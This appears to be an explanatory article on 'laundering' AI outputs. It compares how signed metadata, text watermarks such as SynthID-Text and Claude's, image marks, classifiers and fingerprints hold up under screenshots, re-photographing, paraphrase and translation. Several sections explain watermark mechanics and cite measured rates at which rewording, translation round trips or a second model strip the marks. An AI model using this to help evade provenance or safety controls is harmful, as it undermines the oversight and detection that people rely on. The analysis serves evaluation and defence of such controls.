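# Analog-Hole Laundering: Which AI Output Controls Survive Copying, Conversion and Rewording

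## What is the analog hole, and how does it apply to AI outputs?

The analog hole is a weakness in the copy protection of films, music, pictures and text. People have to see or hear content to use it, and a camera or microphone can capture whatever they see or hear again, without its protection. For example, a film can stay encrypted until it reaches the player, but the player has to decode it to show it on a screen, and a camera can film the screen.

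AI outputs have the same weakness. Companies that run AI systems attach signed records to the images they generate, hide marks in words, pixels or sound, and screen text for dangerous material before the user receives it. These measures are output controls, which mark, identify, block or monitor what an AI system produces. A user can photograph the screen, paste the text into another program or translate it, and the result may be just as useful but no longer carry the record or mark. Passing an output through such a conversion is laundering. Researchers already use the term. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) tests four marking schemes by sending 12,000 generated items through six "laundering pipelines".

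### Three attempts to close the hole

Dan Glickman, then head of the Motion Picture Association of America, explained the analog hole to Congress in November 2005 (House Judiciary Committee, *Content Protection in the Digital Age*, 2006). Most American televisions accepted only an analog signal, so a player had to convert a protected digital film into analog form, which removed the protections. A second device could then turn the analog signal back into an unprotected digital file. Ordinary home equipment could do this, and the law against breaking digital locks did not apply because no lock had been broken.

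Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argued on the blog Freedom to Tinker that the term "analog hole" is misleading because it makes copying analog material sound like an exception to some rule. People can scan any book and record any song.

Macrovision, a copy-protection scheme from the 1980s, interfered with video recorders by adding pulses of excessive voltage to lines of the analog video signal that televisions never display. Most televisions still showed the film normally. But video recorders had a circuit called automatic gain control, which adjusts the recording level to the strength of the incoming signal. The pulses made this circuit overcorrect, so the copy swung between bright and dark.

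Macrovision's copy protection depended on a quirk of the recorders, which a manufacturer could have designed away. Congress removed that option in 1998. Section 1201 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code required new consumer video recorders to either refuse to record a protected signal or record it with a meaningfully distorted picture. The statute exempts signals that a camcorder receives through its lens, so a camcorder filming a television screen did not have to respond to Macrovision.

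The second attempt, the Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005, would have regulated consumer devices that convert analog video to digital. Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced it in December 2005. Converters would have had to detect two marks, CGMS-A and VEIL, obey the copying limits they carried, and pass them on to the next device. Sellers of non-compliant devices would have faced statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per device, and wilful commercial offenders up to five years in prison. The drafters evidently expected the marks to become less effective over time, since the bill let the director of the Patent and Trademark Office order improvements to VEIL's detectors if VEIL became "materially ineffective".

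Felten asked the company that sold VEIL for the specification, because the bill would make it part of the law. Anyone who wanted to read it had to pay $10,000 and promise secrecy, hence the title *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006). Gigi Sohn of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected that the hole served as a safety valve for lawful copying that the digital locks prevented. The bill died in committee. Its last action in LegiList's *Copying processes*, a listing of federal bills, is a referral to a subcommittee in February 2006. Even if it had passed, it would not have covered a camera pointed at a screen, because it applied to devices that take in an analog video signal and a camera takes in light.

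Verance developed Cinavia to stop copies filmed with a camera from playing. It is a mark that engineers add to a film's soundtrack after shooting and before release. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* contrasts such marks with forensic ones, which only help to trace a leak afterwards. In the standard case, which Samsung describes, someone films a movie in a cinema, the camcorder records the mark along with the sound, and a Blu-ray player with a Cinavia detector later won't play the disc. According to Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017), detection became mandatory in all Blu-ray players from February 2012. Verance counts more than 300 million devices with the technology.

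So the mark could pass through a cinema's loudspeakers, the air of the auditorium and a camcorder's microphone, and still be readable. But it may not have stopped much copying. In *Cinavia DRM*, Ganesh T S (2012) argued that people who downloaded camcorder copies or copied their own discs to a hard drive could play them on a computer or a $40 media player, neither of which contained a detector. Cinavia took effect only when a buyer mistook a counterfeit disc for a real one and put it into a licensed player, which then muted the sound. Ganesh T S opposed the scheme and gave no piracy statistics to support this reasoning. But Verance, the scheme's owner, also says that a device with a detector has to read the mark and then stop.

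A mark that survives the analog hole therefore needs a device built to read it, and the person with the copy usually chooses the device. Manufacturers of Blu-ray players cooperated because their licence obliged them to. Ganesh T S put the cost at $10,000 to $300,000 a year for each manufacturer. Without the obligation, they would have had little reason to cooperate, since buyers value a player that won't play some discs less than one that plays them all.

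In *How Watermarks Fail* (2006), Felten argued that watermarks work best when the public doesn't have the detector, as when a rights owner privately scans radio broadcasts for marked songs. Once every household has a detector, an attacker can take one apart to learn where the mark is, or use it to test altered files until one passes. Because copy protection requires detectors in people's homes, Felten thought watermarks were poorly suited to it.

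Some platforms already fail to read the marks on AI outputs. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* is a March 2026 audit in which a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. As with Cinavia, part of the explanation is that some platforms did not read marks that were still in the files. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, which discusses the audit, notes that Instagram recognised some of Meta's images from a field in the file that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not examine, and that Pinterest picked up OpenAI's signed metadata but missed Google's.

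### What a conversion removes and what a control needs

Conversions differ in how much of the output they preserve. Copying, such as pasting text into an email or taking an ordinary screenshot, keeps the content exact or without noticeable changes but leaves the original file behind. Recapture passes the content through the physical world, as when someone photographs a screen, scans a printout or records a loudspeaker, and adds blur, tilt, glare or noise. Rewording, such as paraphrase or translation, keeps the meaning but changes the form. A second model can do roughly the same to a picture by drawing the scene afresh. These categories overlap, since a platform that recompresses an upload both replaces the file and slightly changes the pixels.

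The effect of such a conversion on a control depends on what the control needs to work. Some controls need the original file. The main example is signed metadata, for which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the leading standard. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on authorising the actions of AI agents, describes a signature over a file's bytes as having the greatest possible resistance to forgery and "zero survival to re-encoding". It has both properties because any change to the bytes invalidates the signature, whether a forger or a messaging app made the change.

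A watermark depends on the form of the content, meaning the same words in the same order or the same pixel values within some tolerance. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the watermark in Google's AI-generated images, cites the risk of attached metadata being removed as a reason to put the signal in the picture itself. Embedding the signal is less effective in text because the information lies in the meaning while the watermark lies in the choice of words, as TDWI's *What is AI watermarking* (2026) points out. A paraphrase can therefore keep the information and lose the watermark. Passive detectors, which look for statistical traces of AI generation instead of a planted mark, also depend on form. *SynthID-Image* adds that even a reliable detector would not necessarily establish where an item came from.

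Policy language tends not to distinguish a file from the content it holds. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of policy documents, adopts a Californian definition of provenance that covers both data embedded in the content and data in its metadata. A screenshot does not carry over the metadata, but the embedded data may well remain readable.

A safety classifier that checks an answer for instructions on making a weapon, for example, depends on the meaning. A faithful translation preserves the meaning, so the classifier can still detect the instructions if it can read the new language. A fingerprint depends on a stored record. The provider computes a compact description of each output, keeps it, and compares later copies against it. Conversion can't remove the fingerprint because it isn't stored in the content, but the copy must still resemble the description. In an interview with Cooper in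 *Beyond deepfakes*, John Collomosse of Adobe names metadata, watermarking and fingerprinting as the three pillars of provenance. These depend on the file, the form and the record, respectively.

Unlike all of these controls, a gate checks an output before the user receives it and can block it. Photographing or paraphrasing the output afterwards can't affect that check, though a user may try to have the model disguise the answer first.

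The definitions alone suggest the following pattern, as a starting point for measurement.

| The control depends on | Example | After copying | After recapture | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Signed metadata | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The exact form | Watermark, passive detector | Mostly kept | Weakened | Mostly lost |
| The meaning | Content classifier | Kept | Kept if legible | Kept if faithful |
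| A stored record | Fingerprint | Usually matches | May match | Matches only if the record describes meaning |
| The moment of release | Gate | Has already acted | Has already acted | Has already acted |

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The word "weakened" is too vague to be very useful without numbers. A watermark detector usually computes a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a detection. The true-positive rate is the share of marked items that score above the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that do so by chance.

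Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, including 1,000 written and watermarked by an AI system. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 900 of the AI essays, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. If the university accuses every student whose essay is flagged, about one accusation in eleven is wrong. If students paraphrase the AI essays before submitting them and the true-positive rate falls to 30%, the detector flags only 300 AI essays but still flags 90 human ones, so nearly a quarter of the accusations are wrong. The university could lower the threshold. If that brought the true-positive rate back to 70% but raised the false-positive rate to 10%, the detector would flag 700 AI essays and 900 human ones, and most of the accusations would be wrong.

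Laundering thus lets some items escape detection and makes the remaining detections less trustworthy, even though the detector treats unmarked work exactly as before. A true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate, and the threshold must be set on items outside the test set. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* sets its thresholds on 9,600 items and reports results on the other 2,400. It applies the laundering pipelines to both groups, so its thresholds take those pipelines into account, but a detector in ordinary use may meet conversions that nobody planned for.

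### Accidental, casual and determined laundering

Much laundering is accidental. It happens when a platform processes a file in its usual way and the new copy lacks the evidence of origin. In tests reported in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a digital marker to eight large social platforms. All eight stripped the marker. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description that they had to open.

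In casual laundering, a person chooses to convert the output, often for an ordinary reason, such as taking a screenshot because it is the quickest way to share a picture. TDWI's example is a student who runs an AI-written essay through a paraphrasing tool and probably defeats the watermark without knowing how watermarks work. In determined laundering, someone attacks the control itself by trying several conversions and, where a detector is available, checking the result and trying again. Researchers' attacker scales extend beyond laundering. The highest tier in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* is an insider who forges records with a compromised signing key, which adds a false signal without removing anything.

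People have long disagreed about how useful controls are against determined copiers. Glickman conceded to Congress that committed pirates would break any security measure, and asked instead for protection against "casual misuse", because a thousand people each giving a friend a copy do as much damage as one pirate selling a thousand. The opposing argument is that one good copy is enough to defeat a control. Honig (2003), in a post to a cryptography mailing list, observed that once a single person has a digital copy, even one made with a camcorder in a cinema, everyone on the internet can have it free.

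For AI outputs, which of them is right depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to label most of the synthetic images in circulation, a few laundered ones hardly matter, and stopping platforms from stripping metadata would probably achieve more than a better watermark. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* has a similarly modest goal of making evasion hard enough that most AI content remains identifiable, while accepting that watermarks will be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Honig's argument applies fully in those settings, for example to a forged video of a candidate on the eve of an election.

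Honig's post also contains a limit to the analogy. Copy-protection engineers define the analog hole for non-interactive works, such as films, which a recording can capture completely because they are the same each time they play. Honig thought game programs could perhaps be protected, because a recording of somebody's game does not let anyone else play. A live AI model is more like the game. A user who saves a thousand answers keeps them permanently, in whatever form, but still has to go back to the provider for the next one, and the provider can refuse or close the account. This protection is incomplete, because someone with enough saved answers can train an imitation of the model.

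## Do text watermarks survive paraphrase and translation?

A text watermark lies in the choice of words, so it survives copying, even from a screenshot. Rewording can weaken or remove it, because paraphrase replaces some of the words and translation replaces nearly all of them. A weakened watermark may still be detectable in a long text, so length matters almost as much as how the text was changed.

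### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme on which much later work builds. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each new token it gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one entry at random. The watermark adds three steps before the draw:

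1. A hash function, which the provider can keep secret, turns the previous token into a number.
2. The number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.

The model then samples as usual, but green tokens come up more often. The constant has a large effect only where several tokens have similar scores. After "Barack", the token "Obama" scores so far above all other tokens that adding the constant to their scores changes almost nothing.

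Detection does not require the model. Anyone who has the hash function can rebuild the list at each position and count the green tokens, g, among the T tokens of the text. Text written without knowledge of the lists should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

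With a threshold of 4, about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000 trigger the detector by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this threshold on watermarked 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ at 0.5. The texts averaged about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of those it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised from human writers.

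### How rewording dilutes the mark

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-token text is 70% green. It has 140 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so it scores 5.7. If paraphrasing lowers the green share to 55%, the text has 110 green tokens and scores 1.4. About 8% of unmarked texts would score at least that high by chance.

A paraphrase can remove a larger share of the signal than of the words, because each token's colour depends on the token before it, and the mark at a given position survives only if both tokens do. If a paraphrase kept each token with probability one half, independently of the others, only a quarter of the neighbouring pairs would survive, and three quarters of the signal would be lost. Real paraphrases tend to keep whole phrases, which preserves more pairs for the same number of changed words.

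A longer text can make up for the loss. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to T, but the standard deviation grows only with √T, so z also grows with √T. For the original text, z is 0.4√T, which reaches 4 at 100 tokens. For the paraphrase, z is 0.1√T, which reaches 4 at 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 English words. Cutting the signal to a quarter therefore multiplies the necessary length by sixteen. A detector could still catch a long paraphrased essay, but not a paraphrased email.

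This recovery assumes that the rewriter does not shorten the text and leaves the same small trace of the watermark throughout. If the paraphrase also halved the 200-token text, the score would drop to 1.0. If the green share fell to 50%, a longer text would not make the watermark detectable.

### Tournament sampling and Claude's watermark

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, controls the random draw that picks each token and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Its method, tournament sampling, runs a knockout competition among candidates for the next token. In a three-round tournament, the program first draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. For each round, it computes a 0 or a 1 for each candidate from a secret key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself. It then compares the candidates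 in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and a coin flip settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

When two different words compete, the winner has a 1 unless both had a 0, so winners have a 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half. The detector recomputes these values for every token and every round and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. If the model assigns all the probability to one word, all eight candidates are the same, and the tournament adds no watermark signal. Over many different keys and contexts, each candidate is equally likely to win, so each word appears about as often as it would without the watermark.

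Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic compares it to a board game whose players take their dice rolls from the digits of pi. The moves look random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards. Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. By December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed nineteen models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain sampling settings.

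Anthropic states several other limits. The mark is sparse where accuracy dictates the wording, as when only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code usually has less of it than prose, and text that Claude has only proofread may have too little to detect. Short passages also give the detector too little evidence. Heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing can make the mark undetectable, so failing to find it does not show that a person wrote the text. Finding it shows only that Claude was probably involved, because the detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The mark also does not identify a user.

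Anthropic expects the watermark to partly survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. It says such a rewrite is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is a fair point about a poem, whose value lies in its wording, but a weaker one about a student essay or a piece of propaganda, where the argument and the facts would still be Claude's.

The detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, among others, and plans to widen access. While access is restricted, people cannot easily test altered copies until one escapes detection, an advantage Felten saw in private detectors. Anthropic gives no detection rates for paraphrased text in either document, so the best available evidence comes from tests of related schemes.

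### What happens to marks in paraphrased text

Watermarks survived human paraphrase in an early test. For *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues paid 14 graduate students to rewrite marked passages, trying to remove the mark while keeping the meaning and length. The best could win $100 gift certificates. An automatic similarity measure confirmed that the students had kept the meaning. The detector still found the mark, needing 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. People reuse phrases and long words when they paraphrase, and each reused run of tokens keeps its part of the mark.

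Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the texts. They measured the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. But a detector with an AUC of 0.9 may still miss many marked texts if its threshold is strict enough to avoid false accusations. GPT-3.5 also shortened 600-token texts to about 300 tokens on average, which limits how much extra length can help detection.

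These results are now mostly of historical interest, because they depend on what a rewriter leaves unchanged, and current models can rewrite far more thoroughly than GPT-3.5. Later tests are less favourable. In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a platform called WaterPark and used it to test ten watermarking schemes against twelve kinds of alteration, with three language models and five collections of text. They fixed the false-positive rate at 1%. For paraphrasing, they used Dipper, a language model trained for that task, at several strengths.

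The table shows detection rates for six of the schemes on research-paper conclusions written by the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. The lighter paraphrase nominally changes 20% of the text and the heavier one 40%. Anthropic traces its own method to Aaronson's scheme, proposed in 2022. That scheme gives each possible next word a keyed random number r between 0 and 1 and picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability.

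| Scheme | What the mark at each word depends on | Unaltered | Lighter paraphrase | Heavier paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | The preceding words | 99.3% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| SynthID-Text | The preceding words | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.8% |
| Aaronson's scheme | The preceding words | 99.6% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Fixed green list | Nothing else, as one list serves the whole text | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% |
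| Position-keyed | The word's position in the text | 99.9% | 90.5% | 73.8% |
| Meaning-based list | The meaning of the preceding words | 97.8% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

SynthID-Text and the ordinary green list performed almost identically. After the heavier paraphrase, both marks were undetectable in about half of the texts, as expected for marks that tie each word to its neighbours. This is probably the closest published evidence of how well Claude's mark would survive paraphrase, though Anthropic's version may differ from the one in WaterPark.

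The fixed green list held up much better because a surviving word keeps its colour whatever happens around it. But a fixed list should also be easier for outsiders to learn, and anyone who knows it can remove or forge the mark. In their second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that an outsider can learn even lists that depend on a single preceding token by studying which words the model avoids. The fixed list also needs more text for reliable detection. On unaltered passages of 20 tokens, Liang and colleagues detected only about half of its marks, but all of those from Aaronson's scheme and the position-keyed one. Those two schemes changed the quality of the text more.

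The model that wrote the text mattered as much as the watermarking scheme. After the heavier paraphrase, the detector found the ordinary green-list watermark in 85.8% of web texts from OPT-1.3B but only 33.4% of those from LLaMA3, a more capable model. Part of the gap existed before paraphrasing, when the detection rates were 99.2% and 89.6%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to LLaMA3's more predictable text, which leaves the watermark fewer word choices to influence. Any survival rate quoted for a scheme should therefore specify the model and the kind of text.

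Dipper is a fairly weak rewriter by current standards. For each scheme, Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase 100 texts in which the detector had found the watermark. After one pass, the detection rate was below 30% for every scheme. Repeated rewriting, which is also the idea behind a theorem on the limits of watermarking, lowered the rate to below 15% within a few passes even for the more resilient schemes. The university in the earlier example had a 30% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and nearly a quarter of its accusations were wrong.

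Liang and colleagues leave such strong rewriters out of their main evaluation, arguing that someone with access to one could simply have it write an unmarked text. This is true if the rewriter is as capable as the model that wrote the original. But rewriting a good answer is easier than producing one, so a student could have a weaker, unmarked model reword a solution from a strong, marked one.

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) suggests that a small rewriter is enough to do considerable damage to a different kind of mark, used in mixture-of-experts models. These models consist of many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers trained three secret experts in a model to favour words from a fixed green list. To test a text, the owner runs it through a copy of the model, finds the positions where those experts would have been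 active, and counts the green words that follow. Unlike SynthID-Text, this mark is part of the model's weights, so it still works after someone steals the model.

A 7-billion-parameter model from another family paraphrased 1,000 test texts for each of two marked models. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Paraphrasing weakens this mark by replacing green words and changing which experts the owner's copy would activate. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts after the same treatment, so paraphrasing did not noticeably increase false alarms.

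The mark survived much better when someone copied the model's behaviour instead of rewording its text. te Lintelo and colleagues trained a separate model on the marked models' outputs, and the detector recognised about 80% of its output as marked. A model trained on thousands of marked texts learns the preference for green words itself, whereas a paraphraser overwrites that preference in each text.

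The most dramatic figures come from *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026), which tested whether watermark evidence would meet the standards of American federal courts. Tamim and Khan generated 30 texts with each of three schemes (a green list, a fixed green list and an open-source version of SynthID-Text), had a small model paraphrase them many times, and kept the 846 paraphrases that preserved the meaning. Among paraphrases of texts in which the detector had originally found the watermark, it missed the watermark in all 100 for the green list, all 41 for the fixed green list and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text.

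However, the detectors had found the mark in only 9, 5 and 6 of the 30 originals, so they had already missed 70%, 83% and 80% of the texts. The near-total removal rates therefore rest on 20 texts. These texts were only 50 tokens long. With γ at 0.5, a text of that length needs at least 40 green tokens to reach a z threshold of 4. The 70% green text of the worked example would score only 2.8. The few texts that reach the threshold probably do so narrowly, so losing a few green tokens is enough to put them below it.

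The SynthID-Text detector also had an "uncertain" verdict for scores near its threshold. Of the 30 unaltered texts, 24 fell into that range, and nearly all of the 58 losses after paraphrasing were moves to "uncertain" rather than to "unmarked". More worrying for a court, the detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) as marked, including a standard sentence from typing tests. Tamim and Khan did not test Google's own system. Their experiment best establishes that a text of 50 tokens is too short for a verdict, with or without laundering.

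### Translation

Translation into another language removes nearly all of the excess of green tokens rather than diluting it, and a longer text does not restore it. A detector can still sort the tokens of a French text into green and red, but the translator chose them without knowing the lists. Apart from names, numbers and other tokens that carry over unchanged, they are green about as often as chance predicts.

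*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He et al., 2024) tested translation with two language models and three watermarking schemes, and found that the marks did not reliably carry over into other languages. It also showed that users can easily get around the mark by asking the model a question in one language and translating the answer into the language they need. As a defence, the paper grouped words with the same meaning across languages and gave each group one colour, so that "dog" and "chien" are both green or both red.

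This works only if the model's vocabulary has whole words to group. Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, found that the defence fails in languages for which a model has few whole-word tokens and splits most words into fragments. They proposed translating a suspect text back into the original language before testing it, which needs no change to the watermark.

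How well that could work depends on how much of the mark survives a round trip. Liang and colleagues measured this by using a model to translate English text into French and back, though they treated it as a way to remove marks. The rates below are again at a 1% false positive rate.

| Scheme | OPT-1.3B, web text | LLaMA3, web text | Qwen2.5, paper conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 65.2% | 19.6% | 22.2% |
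| Fixed green list | 65.8% | 34.4% | 92.1% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 92.8% | 81.4% | 66.7% |
| Position-keyed | 15.4% | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| Meaning-based list | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

SynthID-Text, tested only on the paper conclusions, kept 23.2%. On those texts, the round trip through French therefore damaged the ordinary green list and SynthID-Text more than the heavier paraphrase did. Some of the watermark survives, presumably because common English phrases have standard French equivalents and translate back to the same phrases.

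The rest of the table is hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues conclude that the schemes rank consistently across models and kinds of text, but in the translation results the position-keyed scheme comes last with two of the models and first with the third. They attribute its weakness to translation shortening the text and shifting every later word out of position, which fits the results for the first two models but contradicts those for the third. English and French are also closely related languages with good translation tools, so a round trip through a language such as Japanese might well leave less of the watermark.

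### Marks in the meaning of sentences

Paraphrase and translation preserve meaning, so an obvious remedy is to put the watermark in the meaning. SIR, the meaning-based list in the two tables, does this only partly. A neural network summarises the meaning of the preceding text, and the summary determines which words get a bonus. Replacing an earlier word with a synonym should hardly change the summary or the bonuses. But the detector still checks individual words, so replacing a marked word removes its contribution. In WaterPark, SIR did well with OPT-1.3B, keeping 81.4% after the heavier paraphrase, and badly with the two more capable models.

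Other schemes mark whole sentences. SemStamp, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an encoder to map each sentence to a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings are close together. It divides this space into regions and uses the previous sentence to decide which regions are valid for the next one. The model then writes candidate sentences until one lands in a valid region. The detector encodes the sentences of a suspect text, counts how many land in valid regions, and applies the same kind of z-test as for green tokens. If a paraphrase barely changes a sentence's meaning, its point should stay in the same region, even if every word is different. The mark could in principle survive translation too, if the encoder places translations near their originals.

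Marking sentences instead of words requires a longer text, because a text has far fewer sentences than words. If half of the regions are valid, a text in which every sentence carries the mark still needs 16 sentences to reach a score of 4. In the strictest version of the green list, where the model writes only green tokens, 16 tokens are enough. Each sentence gives stronger evidence if fewer regions are valid. With a quarter of them valid, 6 sentences are enough, but the model has to write about four candidates for each sentence it keeps, and the provider pays for all four. A precise statement may have no acceptable alternative in a valid region.

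Splitting, merging or reordering sentences also weakens a sentence-level mark, because it changes both the sentences and the sequence that determines the valid regions. A summary would probably remove most of the mark, since it keeps few of the original sentences. Sentence-level marks tolerate more rewording, but someone who wants only the information in a text can always reword it more than the mark can tolerate.

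### Rewriting with another watermarked model

Many people now paraphrase or translate text with a chatbot, which may add its own watermark. Anthropic says that translations by Claude carry Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word. This includes translations of work by people, such as a novel that a person wrote in French. If Gemini rewrites an essay by Claude, Google's mark may replace Claude's. Search Engine Journal reports that Google marks text from the Gemini app and website with SynthID, while OpenAI's provenance page listed images and audio but not text.

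Each company's detector responds only to its own key, so Anthropic's would find no watermark in the essay that Gemini rewrote. A teacher checking whether a student used AI would have to ask several providers, but Google's watermark would be as useful as Anthropic's. An investigator tracing which model first produced a piece of propaganda would get the wrong answer, because the surviving watermark identifies the last model to reword it.

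The rewritten text also carries a new watermark only if the rewriting model adds one. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer controls the random draw and can leave out any watermark that depends on it, which is why te Lintelo and colleagues put their watermark in the model's weights.

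## Do image and video watermarks survive screenshots, printing and re-photographing?

An image watermark usually survives a screenshot, because a screenshot closely reproduces the picture's pixel values. Printing or photographing the picture changes every pixel value, but a watermark can survive that too if its designers built it to withstand being photographed. Of the everyday conversions, redrawing the picture with another image model is the most likely to erase the watermark, because it keeps the scene but replaces the pixels.

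### From screenshot to camera

A screenshot copies the pixel values sent to the display. The copy may be resized, recompressed and framed by part of a browser window, but the watermark's pattern in the pixels stays largely intact. In July 2026, Google's SynthID mark was still readable in a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people screenshotted it and shared it across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A survival rate cannot be estimated from this one success, because a fake that had lost its mark would not have produced such a story.

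A camera measures the picture afresh, and the picture changes in several ways between the screen or print and the new file.

Colour and brightness change first. Screens and printers cannot reproduce every colour in the file, and cameras adjust exposure and white balance. If the shift is the same across the whole picture, a detector can estimate it and reverse most of it, except in areas it has turned pure black or pure white.

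Perspective changes because people rarely hold a camera exactly square to the picture. For a flat picture and a simple camera, a point at (x, y) moves to

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The eight unknown numbers are the same for every point. Each corner of the picture supplies two equations, so a program that finds all four corners can calculate the numbers and straighten the picture. This makes geometric distortion the easiest part of the damage to reverse. Left uncorrected, it severely disrupts decoding, because the decoder looks for each piece of the pattern in the wrong place.

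Blur, from poor focus or a moving hand, destroys information by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If a mark brightens and darkens alternate pixels by the same amount, averaging each pixel with its neighbour cancels the pattern completely. If the mark instead alternates in bands eight pixels wide, the same averaging cancels it only where two bands meet, at one pixel in eight. But designers usually hide marks in fine detail, where people are least likely to notice them, as Ao, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *AWPD*.

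Photographs of screens often show moiré, the wavy bands that appear when two fine grids overlap, in this case the screen's pixels and the camera sensor's light-sensitive cells. If 100 rows of pixels fall on 98 rows of cells, the photograph has two broad bands that were not in the original image. Software can sometimes filter out regular bands, but it may not be able to separate them from a watermark with a similar pattern.

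The sensor also adds random noise, which no program can subtract because nobody knows its value at each pixel. But averaging over many pixels reduces the noise. If a mark spreads one bit of its message over 400 pixels, the noise in their average is a twentieth of the noise in a single pixel.

Cropping removes part of the picture, possibly including the corners. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) describes two recent remedies. One scheme spreads the message over several regions, and another uses a symmetrical pattern that lets the decoder align an incomplete photograph.

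Finally, the phone compresses the photograph. JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, usually most coarsely for the finest waves. A change that is small compared with the rounding step may disappear, and a detector cannot recover it from the file.

### Training a mark for the camera

The usual way to prepare a mark for all this is to train two neural networks together with a simulated camera between them. Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, did so before AI-generated images were common. They wanted to hide web links in printed photographs, so that a shopper could point a phone at a market stall's picture of a vegetable and get a recipe. Each round of training has four steps:

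1. An encoder takes a picture of 400 × 400 pixels and a random message of 100 bits, and adds a faint pattern to the picture.
2. A program distorts the marked picture at random. It moves the corners by up to 10% of the picture's width, blurs the picture, shifts its colours, adds noise and applies JPEG compression.
3. A decoder tries to read the message from the distorted picture.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce the number of wrong bits and the visible difference from the original picture.

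The distortions are smooth mathematical functions, except for JPEG's rounding, which is replaced by a smooth approximation. Training can therefore trace a wrong bit back through the simulated camera to the encoder and change the pattern that caused it, so nobody has to work out by hand which patterns a camera preserves.

Tancik and colleagues then tested the mark on real devices. They showed 105 marked images on three screens, printed them on three printers, and photographed each version with a webcam, a phone and a professional camera, for a total of 1,890 photographs. On average, the decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With the weakest pair, an office laser printer and the webcam, it still read 95.9% correctly.

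Even when an average of 95.9% of bits are read correctly, some whole messages can't be recovered. StegaStamp protects a 56-bit message with 40 check bits, which can repair errors only if more than 95% of the bits are correct. With the weakest pair, a quarter of the photographs had 94% or fewer correct, so their messages were unreadable.

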